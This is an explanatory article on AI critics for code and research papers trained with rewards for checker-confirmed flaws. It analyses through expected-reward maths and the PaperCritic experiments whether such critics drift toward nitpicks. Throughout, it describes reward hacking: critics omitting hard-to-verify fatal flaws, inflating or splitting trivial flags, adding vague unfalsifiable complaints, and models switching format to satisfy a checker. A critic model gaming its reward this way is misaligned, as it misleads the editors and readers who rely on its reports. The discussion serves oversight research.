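# AI critics rewarded for checkable flaws, and whether they drift toward nitpicks

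## Rewarding a critic only for flaws that can be checked

An AI critic is a language model that reads a piece of work, such as a computer program, a mathematical proof, a chatbot's answer or a scientific paper, and reports what is wrong with it. The report is usually a list of flags, each criticizing one specific thing in the work. An early example is CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) built at OpenAI and described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. It took a question and a chatbot's answer, mostly Python code, and returned comments attached to quoted lines of the answer.

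People build critics because checking work is slow and often harder than producing it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, list critics among the methods of "scalable oversight", which aim to let people supervise AI systems whose output even experts struggle to verify. Scientific publishing has a similar bottleneck. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, reviewed 230 publications and institutional records and concluded that writing papers and writing reviews both scale quickly, while validating evidence and judging soundness still take a lot of work. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports pilots of a critic for research papers at STOC and ICML, two major computer science conferences, where authors could run the tool on a paper before submitting it.

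### How training pays a critic

In reinforcement learning, the critic model writes several critiques, each receives a numerical score (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make critiques like the high-scoring ones more probable. What the critic learns therefore depends heavily on where the reward comes from.

The reward can come from people. McAleese and colleagues had contractors rate critiques, then used the ratings to train a reward model, which scores outputs during training in place of a human or a program. They then trained CriticGPT to score well on that model. Human judgement of this sort is expensive because a contractor took a median of around fifty minutes to write a critique of a single answer. It is also noisy. The raters agreed fairly well on whether a critique had caught a particular bug they already knew about, but noticeably less on whether it contained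 nitpicks or had missed anything serious.

Research papers pose the same difficulty. In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to grade the same 226 criticisms of seven machine learning papers. The experts' rankings correlated at 0.64 on whether a criticism rested on correct premises and at 0.56 on how severe the problem was, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The gap between the two correlations is small and the sample covers few papers, but neither correlation is high enough to make a clean training signal.

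Reward models are also vulnerable to reward hacking. They only approximate human judgement, so a model in training may find outputs that score well without being good. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, gives this as the reason for not using neural reward models in training on reasoning tasks. The company's earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) preferred fixed rules wherever a rule could determine whether an answer was correct, because rules are "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". *Tulu 3* (2024) named the general method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verification function replaces the reward model, and the model in training earns reward only when the function confirms its output.

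It is easy to see how this would carry over to a critic of research. Suppose a critique contains n flags. A checker takes each flag and returns 1 if it can confirm the flaw and 0 if it cannot, and the reward is the total:

R = c(f₁) + c(f₂) + … + c(fₙ)

Here c(fᵢ) is the checker's result for flag i. This scheme rewards only flags that the checker confirms, called verified detections. (A trainer can also penalize flags that the checker rejects, which changes how many flags the critic should write to maximize its reward.) The checker might be a script that recomputes a sum, a proof assistant that tests a derivation, a text search that compares a quotation with its source, or an answer key. McAleese and colleagues, for example, paid contractors to insert bugs into code and record what they had inserted. These deliberate errors, called planted errors, give the trainer known flaws to compare with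 the critic's flags.

Rewarding a critic only for checkable flaws is attractive because a confirmed error takes almost no effort to score, and the critic cannot earn the reward by sounding severe. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names only one remaining failure mode for verifiable rewards, which is output that passes the check without being correct. That seems about right for a maths problem, where a correct answer is all that is needed. But a critic's flag can pass the check and be correct, yet still be useless to anyone deciding whether to believe the paper.

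*ReCrit* (2026) trains a scientific critic on closed-form questions, rewarding it when a wrong initial answer becomes right and penalising it when a right one becomes wrong. The paper lists the restriction to such questions as its main limitation, since open-ended work would need stronger judges. Ryu and colleagues train on whole papers, but their reward is not limited to what a program can confirm. One reward model rates whether a criticism is correct, and another rates whether it threatens the paper's main claims. This makes severity part of the reward again, but it also reintroduces the learned judge that verifiable rewards were supposed to remove.

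### An invented trial

One made-up paper will serve as the running example. It reports a trial of a new pneumonia drug with 100 treated patients and 100 controls. Twelve treated patients died and 21 controls did, and the paper concludes that the drug saves lives. The paper has two flaws:

- A table splits the treated patients into age groups of 31, 42 and 27 and prints the total as 101. The rows add up to 100.
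- All the treated patients came from one hospital and all the controls from another.

A flaw is checkable if a program, a reference answer or a quick look at the text can confirm it. For example, a script can confirm in a second that a paper gives a wrong total, even if correcting the total would change none of the paper's claims.

The recruitment is a design flaw, a fault in a study's setup that can be established only with judgement or new data. Perhaps the controls' hospital admits sicker patients or has fewer nurses at night. Either could produce the gap in deaths even if the drug had no effect. The paper's numbers cannot separate the effect of the hospital from that of the treatment, because the two always vary together. An experienced reviewer would probably call this fatal. To establish that the hospital and not the drug made the difference, someone would have to run another trial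 and randomly assign patients to the drug or the control group within each hospital.

Anyone can check in the methods section that the patients came from two hospitals, but no script can confirm that this ruins the conclusion. A trainer who wants a clean signal will reward a flag only if the fault itself can be confirmed, not just the fact behind it.

In March 2020 a French team published a small study of hydroxychloroquine, an antimalarial drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. According to Health Policy Watch's *Publisher Retracts Controversial COVID-19 Treatment Study* (2025), the treated patients were all in Marseille, while the controls came from Marseille, Nice, Avignon and Briançon. A systematic review, *Efficacy and Safety of Anti-malarial Drugs (Chloroquine and Hydroxy-Chloroquine)*, notes in a table that the two groups came from different centres, but it was harder to judge how much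 this mattered. One of the study's authors, Valérie Giordanengo, later objected that the virus tests in Marseille and Nice had used different techniques or been interpreted under different recommendations. The publisher retracted the paper in the journal's January 2025 edition, citing research ethics, the conduct of the study and methodological concerns from three authors. Five other authors disputed the grounds. The retraction does not settle how much the separate centres mattered, whereas anyone could quickly settle a dispute over an arithmetic error by redoing the sum.

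### Nitpicks, false flags and severity

A nitpick is a flag that is correct but of negligible or minor severity, where severity means how far a flaw, if real, undermines the main claims of the work. The flag about the total of 101 is a nitpick. A false flag is a different thing, because the flaw it describes does not exist. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a GPT-5-based checker over published AI papers and came across cases of both. In one paper a bound shrank with the square root of the sample size. The software that converted the PDF into text dropped the root sign, and the checker then reported an error in a formula that was right. (An automatic verifier reading the same garbled text would presumably have confirmed it, so "hard to fake" is not the same as infallible.)

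McAleese and colleagues asked their raters about nitpicks and "fake problems" in separate questions, because a critique that is partly wrong may still be more useful than one that only nitpicks. For example, one critique of a program might correctly describe a serious bug but also make a false claim, while another points out two minor quibbles. If the reward only counts verified detections, and the checker can confirm the bug and both quibbles, the first critique scores 1 and the second scores 2.

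It is tempting to assume that whatever a script can confirm must be trivial. It need not be. Verifiability, the probability that the checker confirms a flaw given that the flaw is real, and severity are separate properties, and the invented trial can supply all four combinations:

| | Minor | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable | Age groups add up to 100, but the table prints 101 | Weekly deaths among treated patients add up to 21, but the table prints 12 |
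| Needs judgement or new data | A patient satisfaction survey, which the conclusions never use, may have leading questions | Treated patients and controls came from different hospitals |

The same script can check both errors in the top row. The fatal one is a pair of swapped digits, and correcting them gives the drug group as many deaths as the control group, so the result disappears. The survey flaw is in the opposite corner. Deciding whether the survey's wording pushed patients towards kind answers would take an expert or a new survey, and the answer would hardly matter to the question of whether the drug saves lives.

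Real papers contain both minor and serious checkable errors. Bianchi and colleagues describe a robotics paper that gives the length of each optimisation run as 500 steps in the text and 1,000 in a table. Their human reviewer and the AI checker both called this error minor. In a control theory paper, the checker flagged a proof that divides one probability distribution by another where the ratio does not exist. The human reviewer found that this mistake invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

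Another of their cases shows that confirming a serious error can take little work. A paper on neural networks for graphs included a theorem that, under certain conditions, its method never gives two different graphs the same summary. The checker objected to a step in the proof, and the human reviewer then built a counterexample. It uses two graphs, each with two unconnected nodes. The nodes carry the numbers 0 and 2 in one graph, and 1 and 3 in the other. A network layer swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. Pooling the numbers from before and after the layer gives 0, 1, 2 and 3 for both graphs, so the theorem is false as stated. A few lines of code would confirm this.

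Rewarding a critic for finding checkable flaws therefore also rewards it for finding some fatal ones. How often checkable flaws are serious is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between fields that rely on proofs and fields that study patients.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a critic does. Precision is the share of its flags that meet a stated standard, and recall is the share of the known flaws that it reports.

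Suppose experts have found five flaws in the invented trial: the wrong total, three other small slips, and the problem with the two hospitals. A critic returns six flags, of which four identify the wrong total and the other small slips, and two are false. If a flag only has to be correct, precision is 4/6, or 67%, and recall is 4/5, or 80%. If it has to be both correct and serious, precision is 0/6 and recall is 0/1. The critic gets 80% recall under the first standard despite missing the one flaw that should stop a reader from believing the paper.

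A precision figure means little without the standard for what counts as a flaw. Bianchi and colleagues count any genuine mistake. Human reviewers confirmed 263 of the 316 flags they examined, a precision of 83.2%. To measure recall, the team planted 90 errors in copies of its members' own papers, and the checker found 60% of them, averaged over three runs. Ryu and colleagues count a criticism only if it is correct and raises at least a moderate concern about a main claim. They collected about 23,000 criticisms of machine learning papers from human reviewers and a language model, and had another model grade them. It rated 27.1% correct and substantive, 27.9% correct but not substantive, and 45.0% not correct. The precision of these criticisms is therefore 27% by Ryu and colleagues' standard, but 55% if they only have to be correct.

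### Three predictions

People who worry about rewarding a critic for verified detections tend to treat three predictions as one, but the predicted problems can occur separately. A critic might include the flag about the hospitals along with forty trivial ones, or it might return only two flags, both trivial, and leave the hospitals out.

One prediction is that training will lead the critic to report trivial checkable flaws instead of fatal design flaws. It would learn to report the total of 101 and stop mentioning the hospitals, because only the total is rewarded. A test would run the model on papers with known design flaws before and after training. Lower recall of design flaws alongside higher recall of checkable flaws would support the prediction, while steady or improved recall of design flaws would count against it. A trained critic that misses the hospitals is weak evidence by itself,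 since the model may have missed them before training. A better test would add a second copy of the model, trained in the same way except that its reward also covers design flaws, because any long training might change what a critic reports.

The prediction about quantity is that minor flags will multiply. This would be flag inflation, meaning growth in the number of flags without matching growth in the number of serious flaws found. A rising flag count alone would not show it, because a more thorough critic also raises more flags. A critic that goes from five flags per paper to fifteen but still finds one serious flaw per paper would support the prediction. A flat count, or one that rises in step with the number of serious flaws, would be evidence against it. It also matters whether the extra flags are correct. If they are correct but trivial, the critic has learned to collect small confirmed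 errors. If they are false, it has more likely learned that wrong guesses aren't penalized, and a deduction for rejected flags might fix that without reducing the nitpicks.

The last prediction is that a paper without checkable errors will pass for sound. If the total in the invented trial were corrected to 100, a script would find nothing wrong, but the conclusion would be as shaky as before. To test the prediction, a critic could review two versions of the paper with identical numbers, one that recruits both groups at both hospitals and one that recruits each group at a different hospital. The same clean verdict for both would support the prediction, and a lower verdict for the second would count against it. If the critic returns only an empty list and no verdict, the test has to check whether the editor or program reading the list treats "no flags" as "no flaws".

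## What the reward predicts about which flaws are reported, and how many

A short calculation shows which flags this kind of reward encourages. Let p be the critic's confidence that a flaw is real, and let v be the flaw's verifiability, the probability that the checker confirms it if it is real. Assume for the moment that the checker never confirms a flaw that isn't there. The chance of a confirmation is then p times v. If a confirmed flag earns 1 and an unconfirmed one costs c (a fixed penalty, unrelated to the checker's result c(f) in the earlier formula), the expected reward for raising the flag is:

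pv − c(1 − pv) = pv(1 + c) − c

Reporting a flaw increases the critic's expected reward only if pv is greater than c/(1 + c). The critic's best policy is to report every flaw above that threshold and omit every flaw below it, regardless of severity.

### The wrong total and the two hospitals

Suppose c is 0.5, which puts the threshold at one third. The critic assigns a 95% probability to the total of 101 in the invented trial being wrong, and the checker confirms errors of this kind 98% of the time. This makes pv 0.931 and the expected reward for flagging the total about 0.90. The critic also assigns a 90% probability to the comparison being ruined because the two groups were recruited at different hospitals. The checker relies on an answer key that only occasionally lists such flaws, so v is 0.1, pv is 0.09 and the expected reward is about −0.37. A critic that maximizes its reward will report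 the wrong total but not the recruitment flaw.

Even if the critic were certain of the problem with the hospitals, pv would be only 0.1, well short of a third. The critic therefore leaves the problem out whether it is 10% or 90% sure of it, and a reader can infer nothing about the hospitals from its silence. A flag about a sum increases the expected reward once the critic is a little over 34% sure, so the best policy includes complaints about sums that are probably correct.

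The reward does not favour trivial flaws for being trivial. Flagging the swapped digits in the death count earns 0.90, the same as flagging the wrong total. The critic leaves out fatal flaws only to the extent that they are hard to check.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the same kind of threshold for ordinary questions. The paper proposes stating a confidence target and the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only above 50% confidence, and with a penalty of 9, only above 90%. (The paper also pairs a penalty of 2 with 75%, where the formula gives 3.) A grader who has the right answers can confirm any correct one, so v is close to 1 and confidence alone determines whether answering raises the expected reward. The critic's task is harder only because v can be lower.

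Checkers sometimes confirm errors that aren't there. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of mistakes by automatic verifiers. On one set of maths problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. If a checker of flaws were that lenient, it would confirm a made-up flaw 33.6% of the time, just above the one-third threshold. The simple formula suits rule-based checkers better, since those that compare answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones.

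### Penalties and limits on length

None of this suppression happens without a penalty or some other limit. If c is 0 and the critique can be any length, every flag with some chance of confirmation adds to the expected reward. The flag about the hospitals is worth 0.09, so the best policy includes it. The plain count of verified detections therefore pushes nothing out. (If v is exactly 0, the flag earns nothing and costs nothing, and the reward gives the critic no reason either to keep it or to drop it.)

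A trainer would probably want some penalty, though, because a critic that loses nothing by guessing should guess as often as it can. The table shows how the size of the penalty affects the two flags and a batch of ten minor flags, each with a 0.6 chance of confirmation.

| Penalty c | Threshold for pv | Wrong total | Two hospitals | Ten minor flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 6.0 |
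| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.92 | about 0 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.90 | −0.37 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.86 | −0.82 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.72 | −2.64 | −6.0 |

Reporting the fatal design flaw, the one involving the hospitals, increases the critic's expected reward only until the penalty reaches about 0.1, while reporting the ten minor flaws increases it until the penalty reaches 1.5. Between those values, the policy with the highest expected reward reports all ten minor flaws and omits the fatal one. If a trainer raises the penalty to get rid of nitpicks, the critic will stop reporting the design flaw long before it stops reporting the minor ones.

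The table treats a flag that the checker cannot settle as if it were false. Suppose the trainer charges the penalty only when the checker shows that a flag is wrong, and gives 0 when it reaches no verdict. Suppose also that the checker is as good at refuting imaginary flaws as it is at confirming real ones, so that it settles a fraction v of each. The expected reward becomes:

v × [p − c(1 − p)]

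Now v scales the result but doesn't affect whether it is positive. With c at 0.5, the critic should report any flaw it is more than a third sure of, including the flaw about the hospitals, which earns 0.085. This looks like the simplest way to stop a penalty from suppressing design flaws. The drawback is that the critic is never penalized for complaints too vague for any checker to refute. For example, "The sample may not be representative" fits almost every paper, so a critic could add it to every review.

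A limit on length brings the problem back even without a penalty. If a critique may contain only five flags, the critic maximizes its reward by choosing the five with the highest pv. The flag about the hospitals, at 0.09, would be left out if the critic found five slips that the checker was more likely to confirm. Even a sum that the critic thinks has a 10% chance of being wrong would rank higher, at 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098. Leaving unsettled flags out of the score doesn't help much, because the hospitals flag would then score 0.085, still far below the 0.91 for the wrong total. In a paper with hardly any numbers to dispute, the hospitals flag would still be included.

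### Effort, and an older result about pay

A critic also has to find a flaw before it can flag it. Adding up three age groups takes one line of reasoning. Working out that separate hospitals could explain a gap in deaths takes longer, and a model in training usually has a limited number of words for reasoning. If the sum takes 50 words and the hospital explanation takes 500, the reward per word is about a hundred times higher for the sum, even without a penalty. A critic that learns to use its words on sums may never become 90% sure about the hospital explanation, because it won't have considered it.

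Economists know this problem from the study of pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to teach the skills on the test. In the main version of the paper's model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and how burdensome the work is depends only on the total attention it takes. Raising the pay for one task then draws attention away from the others.

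Their example of a home builder is an extreme case of this. An owner can easily measure whether the work finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the builder ignores those. Any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to put all attention into punctuality, which makes the job worthless. With a fixed fee, the builder still does some work and divides it however the owner asks. This is because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point. The best contract within the model is therefore a fixed fee with no bonus, even for a builder who doesn't mind financial risk.

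If checkable flaws correspond to test scores and design flaws to creative thinking, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that a critic rewarded for the first will report fewer of the second. But this prediction depends on the two tasks competing for attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider tasks where effort on one makes the other easier, and find that a stronger incentive for the measured task is then desirable. This could easily be true of a critic. To check the numbers in the invented trial, it has to read the tables and the methods section closely, and the methods section is where it would learn about the two hospitals. A reward for finding wrong totals might then increase the number of confounds it reports. The theory alone doesn't determine which will happen.

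The analogy also fails in other ways. A builder on a fixed fee still builds, but a model that receives the same reward for every critique learns nothing from it. The closest equivalent to a fixed fee is to skip this training, which makes sense only if the model already reports design flaws reasonably well. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument against any bonus also requires the job to be worthless without the unmeasured part, whereas a list of confirmed arithmetic errors has some value on its own, as long as readers know that it contains nothing else.

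Another of their results may carry over better to critics than to employees. In their model, an employer who can divide tasks between two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other the rest, with weak incentives. They warn that this is often impossible, since a factory worker can always trade care for speed. But it's easy to run two critics on the same paper, so a trainer could reward one for verified detections and develop the other by different means.

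Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, makes a similar distinction. Hullman considers current AI well suited to basic integrity checks, such as finding plagiarism or fake citations, but objects to ranking papers by detectable signs of quality without saying what those signs are supposed to show. Hullman also applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result, but to the scientists under review, who would put more effort into whatever the AI reviewer detects and less into things like stronger theory. This is a second way unmeasured quality can suffer, even if the critic itself works well.

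### How many flags the reward pays for

A reward that sums over flags encourages a critic to report more of them. With c at 0.5, each of the ten minor flags in the table earns 0.4, for a total of 4.0, while a single flag about a fatal flaw earns at most 1. The penalty sets the lowest chance of confirmation at which another flag is still worth adding, but it doesn't limit the number of flags. Here that threshold is one third, so about two out of three flags at the threshold will fail.

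A real paper contains only so many slips, which puts some limit on how many flaws a critic can report. A critic could report more by dividing one slip into several. For the total of 101, it might separately flag the table, a percentage calculated from the total and the sentence that repeats it. A checker that looks at each flag separately would confirm all three, so the trainer needs a rule for merging duplicates.

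The same reward can increase or decrease the number of flags, depending on how the model behaves before training. If an untrained critic sees ten small slips and mentions only two, training will teach it to mention the rest, which would be flag inflation. If it instead starts out making twenty wild guesses, each with a 0.2 chance of confirmation, each guess lowers the expected reward at c = 0.5, so training should remove them.

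Trainers can avoid rewarding quantity by rewarding precision, the share of a critique's flags that the checker confirms, but this overcorrects badly. A critique that flags only the wrong total has an expected score of 0.93. Adding one of the minor flags lowers the expected score to about 0.77, and adding the hospitals flag instead lowers it to 0.51. The critic therefore scores best by reporting only the flag most likely to be confirmed. If an empty critique scores 0, the critic also scores best by reporting something on a flawless paper, because even a flag that is very unlikely to be confirmed has an expected score above 0.

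### Severity weights

An obvious fix is to weight the reward by severity. Suppose a confirmed fatal flaw earns 10 and a confirmed minor one still earns 1. With c at 0.5, the expected reward for flagging the hospitals is 10 × 0.09 minus 0.5 × 0.91, or about 0.45. Any weight above roughly 5 would make it positive. Flagging the swapped digits is now worth about 9.3, as much as 23 of the minor flags, so severity weights also reduce the pull towards nitpicks wherever the fatal flaw is checkable.

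The fix is less reliable for design flaws. If a critique may contain only one flag and there is no penalty, flagging the hospitals is worth 0.90 and flagging the wrong total is worth 0.93, so the reward still favors the trivial flag. The weight needed also grows quickly as verifiability (v) falls. At v = 0.01, it would have to be about 55 before the flag was worth raising.

Someone also has to decide what counts as fatal. If the critic labels its own flags, we should expect it to call every typo fatal. A language model could grade the flags, but then the trainer is relying on a learned judge again. A trainer who plants the errors can set their severity in advance, but the critic will then practise only on the kinds of flaw the trainer thought to plant.

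### Weighting by verifiability, and the missing biopsies

Another fix is to set the reward for a confirmed flag to 1/v, so that flaws the checker rarely confirms bring a larger reward when it does confirm them. In medicine, patients with a suspicious scan usually get a biopsy and patients with a clear scan usually don't, so doctors learn about few of the cancers that the scan missed. Begg and Greenes (1983) worked out a closely related correction for this bias.

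Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate the correction with 500 invented patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with clear scans, only 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Begg and Greenes' method assumes that patients with the same scan result have the same cancer rate, whether or not they had a biopsy. That gives an estimated 50 cancers among all 400 patients with clear scans and about 67 among all 100 with abnormal scans. By this estimate, the scan detected 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

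A critic's recall can look higher than it is for much the same reason. Suppose a set of papers contains 60 checkable flaws and 40 design flaws, and the critic reports 54 of the checkable flaws and 4 of the design flaws. A trainer who knows only about the checkable flaws will calculate its recall as 90%, but its recall across all 100 flaws is 58%.

In the medical correction, each biopsied patient with a clear scan counts as ten, because one in ten such patients had a biopsy. Giving each confirmed flag a reward of 1/v applies the same correction to flags. At v = 0.1, a confirmed flag about the hospitals gets a reward of 10, and the expected reward is again about 0.45. This matches the result for severity weights only because 1/0.1 happens to be 10. A flag about the patient survey's leading questions would have the same expected reward if it had the same p and v, because inverse weighting corrects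 for how hard a flaw is to check and does nothing about nitpicks.

Putting a large weight on a rare confirmation also makes the reward very noisy. The flag about the hospitals would lose half a point 91 times out of 100 and gain ten points the other nine. A trainer would need about 180 flags like it before their average reward was two standard errors above zero. Cronin and Vickers found the medical correction unstable for a related reason. If one cancer instead of two had turned up among the 40 biopsied patients with clear scans, the corrected detection rate would have been 87% instead of 77%.

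The trainer also has to know v. Begg and Greenes' method assumes that only the scan result affects who gets a biopsy. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues point out in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2011) that the data at hand cannot show whether something unrecorded also played a part. For a critic the assumption is false, because the checker's success depends on the kind of flaw, so the trainer would need a separate estimate of v for each kind. Estimating v for confounds requires knowing which confounds are real, and the checker can't determine that. If the trainer believes v is 0.1 when it is 0.02, the hospitals go back to losing about 0.31 per flag.

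Such corrections already exist for verifiable rewards in general. Gupta and Joshi describe one that adjusts the training signal for the checker's known rates of false acceptance and false rejection. It becomes noisy as the checker's accuracy approaches chance. Another correction worked well when a checker wrongly rejected certain formats, but failed when the answer key repeated the model's mistakes, even when it was given the true error rates. A critic and an answer key that miss the same confounds would be a similar case.

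The medical comparison has two further limits. First, a biopsy would have settled the question for most of the patients who didn't have one, but only another trial would settle the question of the hospitals. Second, a critic learns from the biased score, so the bias changes what it reports, whereas a scanner works the same way however badly doctors estimate its accuracy.

De Groot and colleagues describe a harder case that is closer to the critic's. When doctors use a PET scan to look for spreading cancer of the oesophagus, they can biopsy only the spots that light up, because they don't know where else to put the needle. Similarly, the checker can't check a flaw that the critic never mentions, so a reward based on flags alone doesn't penalize the critic for leaving it out.

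### Recall terms

A recall term does penalize omissions. The trainer starts with a reference list of known flaws and adds a bonus for each one the critique mentions. If the experts who write the list include the hospitals whenever they are a real problem, a bonus of a little over 0.41 is enough to offset the expected loss of 0.37. If the experts overlook half of such problems, the bonus has to be twice as large.

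Ryu and colleagues use this approach in PaperCritic, where the reward is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low, so it removes the incentive to stop after one safe flag. The invented trial has five known flaws. Ignoring PaperCritic's severity cut-off, one correct flag has perfect precision but a recall of only 1/5, for an F1 of 0.33. Reporting all four slips raises F1 to 0.89, and adding the hospital flaw raises it to 1.

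The result changes if the list contains only flaws the checker has confirmed. Reporting the four slips alone then scores 1. Adding the flaw about the hospitals counts as a false flag and lowers the score to 0.89. So a recall term rewards reporting design flaws only if someone has put them on the list.

### When the checker can confirm nothing

All of these repairs fail when v is 0. A severity weight multiplies a reward the critic never receives, so the critic still loses c every time it flags the flaw. The weight 1/v is undefined, and the flaw never appears in a list of the checker's confirmations.

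The reason is the same for all of them. If the checker returns "unconfirmed" both when the controls' hospital in the trial really did have worse care and when the two hospitals were equally good, no formula based on its results can reward the correct flag more than the false one. The trainer could add a fixed bonus for any comment on study design, but then the critic would get the most reward by making one about every paper. Someone has to supply the missing information, for example by planting a confound in an otherwise sound study and recording it in the answer key. Then v is no longer 0 for that flaw.

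### Whether training would get there

The calculation describes the best possible policy, which a trained model may not reach. One requirement is that the critic act on its confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that the confidence of Google's Gemma 27B predicted when it would decline to answer. But when the instructions stated a confidence threshold, Gemma gave too little weight to its confidence, according to a statistical model fitted to its behaviour. Each extra percentage point of confidence offset only about 0.66 points of threshold.

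Training may not set the threshold exactly either. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) found that the size of the reward gives a model little direct signal for distinguishing confidence targets, and its method needed a special schedule of targets during training. A critic trained with a penalty of 0.5 could easily end up with a threshold of 0.2 or 0.5 instead of a third. That would change which minor flags it reports, but the hospitals, at 0.09, would be below all of these thresholds.

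Noise is probably a bigger obstacle. If the critic receives one score for a whole critique, and that critique also contains the ten minor flags, luck on those flags shifts the total by about 2.3 points in either direction. Leaving out the flag about the hospitals improves the total by only 0.37 on average, so it would take a few hundred critiques with the flag, and as many without it, to see the difference clearly. A short training run might leave the flag in place because its penalty is hard to detect.

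Given enough training, models learn to avoid what a checker consistently refuses to reward. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on sums with several decimal numbers and deliberately made the checker reject correct answers in one common format. The models first unlearned the format, then improved at arithmetic, and ended up close to where they would have been with an accurate checker. Gupta and Joshi report that a model switched to Chinese when its checker rejected correct answers in English.

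Those models could write the same correct answer another way and get the reward. A critic loses nothing of value by giving up a rejected format. But if the checker rejects nearly every flag about study design, rewording the flag won't help, and the critic would have to stop reporting those flaws to avoid rejection.

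## Training experiments with reviewers of research papers

PaperCritic, a model that Ryu and colleagues trained to criticize machine learning papers, is the closest thing to a test of these predictions. Its reward covers severity as well as correctness, so it differs from the scheme discussed here. But they also trained copies with one part of the reward removed. The copy without the severity judge gives some idea of what happens when the reward no longer depends on whether a correct flag matters.

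### Grading 23,000 flags

The training data, PaperSound-23K, comes from 989 papers submitted between 2020 and 2023 to ICLR, a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. Ryu and colleagues split the human reviews into individual flags and had a language model, GPT-5.2, write more. This gave them 23,215 flags, or about 23 per paper, and people wrote 62% of them.

A second model, GPT-5.4, then graded every flag on three scales:

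- Correctness, which the paper calls soundness. A flag is correct only if every factual premise it depends on is true.
- Link to a main claim, from 0 to 3.
- Severity, from 0 to 3. A 0 is cosmetic, a 1 is a gap that more evidence could probably fill, a 2 puts the central evidence at moderate risk, and a 3 breaks the main conclusion.

A flag is "substantive" if it scores at least 2 for both link and severity. Among the correct flags, 94.6% had a clear link to a main claim, but only 49.2% were at least moderately severe. If a critic wrote correct flags in these proportions and was rewarded only for correctness, about half of the flags it was rewarded for would be minor. Ordinary reviews probably contain a higher proportion of minor points, because Ryu and colleagues had already filtered out flags that were purely about wording, formatting or missing citations.

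This standard of correctness is much looser than the one a script applies. For example, the grader could read in the methods section that the invented trial's two groups came from different hospitals, see that the objection follows, and call the flag correct without anyone running a new trial. A flag about missing evidence is also correct if the evidence is missing. In the expected-reward calculation, design flaws therefore have high verifiability here. PaperCritic can't show what happens to flaws the checker can't confirm, but it's a better test of whether correct nitpicks crowd out correct serious flags.

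GPT-5.2 wrote 38% of the flags but 72.8% of those that were both correct and substantive. About half of its flags met both criteria, compared with roughly one in eight of the human ones. This may be because GPT-5.2 was instructed to raise concerns that matter to the paper's main contributions, while human reviewers write for several purposes. GPT-5.4 may also be biased towards text from a closely related model. Ryu and colleagues' three expert graders agreed with GPT-5.4 on the combined label about as well as they agreed with each other (correlations of 0.62 and 0.60), which is reassuring, although their sample was small.

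### The reward and its parts

Ryu and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model with four billion parameters, to reproduce correct and substantive flags, up to nine per paper. Then, during reinforcement learning, the model wrote six reviews of each paper at a time.

Each review's score was its F1. For precision, a flag counted only if it passed both the correctness model and the severity model, which also judged the flag's link to a main claim. For recall, a third model compared the review with a reference list of about six correct and substantive flags per paper. A flag matched a listed flag if it made essentially the same criticism and was at least as specific.

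The table gives results on 100 papers that the team kept out of training, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. Precision is the percentage of flags that are both correct and substantive, even for copies whose reward ignored one of those standards. Recall is the percentage of the reference list that the critic covered.

| Critic | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 11.3 | 29.6 | 11.2 |
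| After fine-tuning | 23.0 | 25.6 | 16.6 |
| Full reward (PaperCritic) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| Without the severity model | 52.8 | 35.2 | 36.1 |
| Without reference matching | 65.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| Without the correctness model | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
| Precision counted by reference matches | 22.3 | 47.5 | 25.7 |

(F1 is an average over papers, so it can't be recovered from the other two columns.)

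Training with the full reward doubled the critic's precision and recall. Claude Opus 5, a far larger model without this training, covered 73.8% of the reference list, but only 29.3% of its flags were correct and substantive. PaperCritic's advantage over the large models is that it is more selective, but it still misses many serious flaws that Opus 5 reports.

### Without the severity model

The copy trained without the severity model reached a precision of 52.8%, slightly above PaperCritic's and more than double the figure after fine-tuning. If removing the reward for severity were enough to make a critic drift toward nitpicks, the copy should have filled its reviews with correct but minor flags, which would have lowered its precision. Had its correct flags covered serious and minor flaws in the same proportions as the dataset, its precision could not have exceeded about 49%, even with no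 false flags. Its recall of serious flaws also rose during reinforcement learning, from 25.6% to 35.2%. This is evidence against simple displacement, in which training makes a critic drop the serious flaws it used to report.

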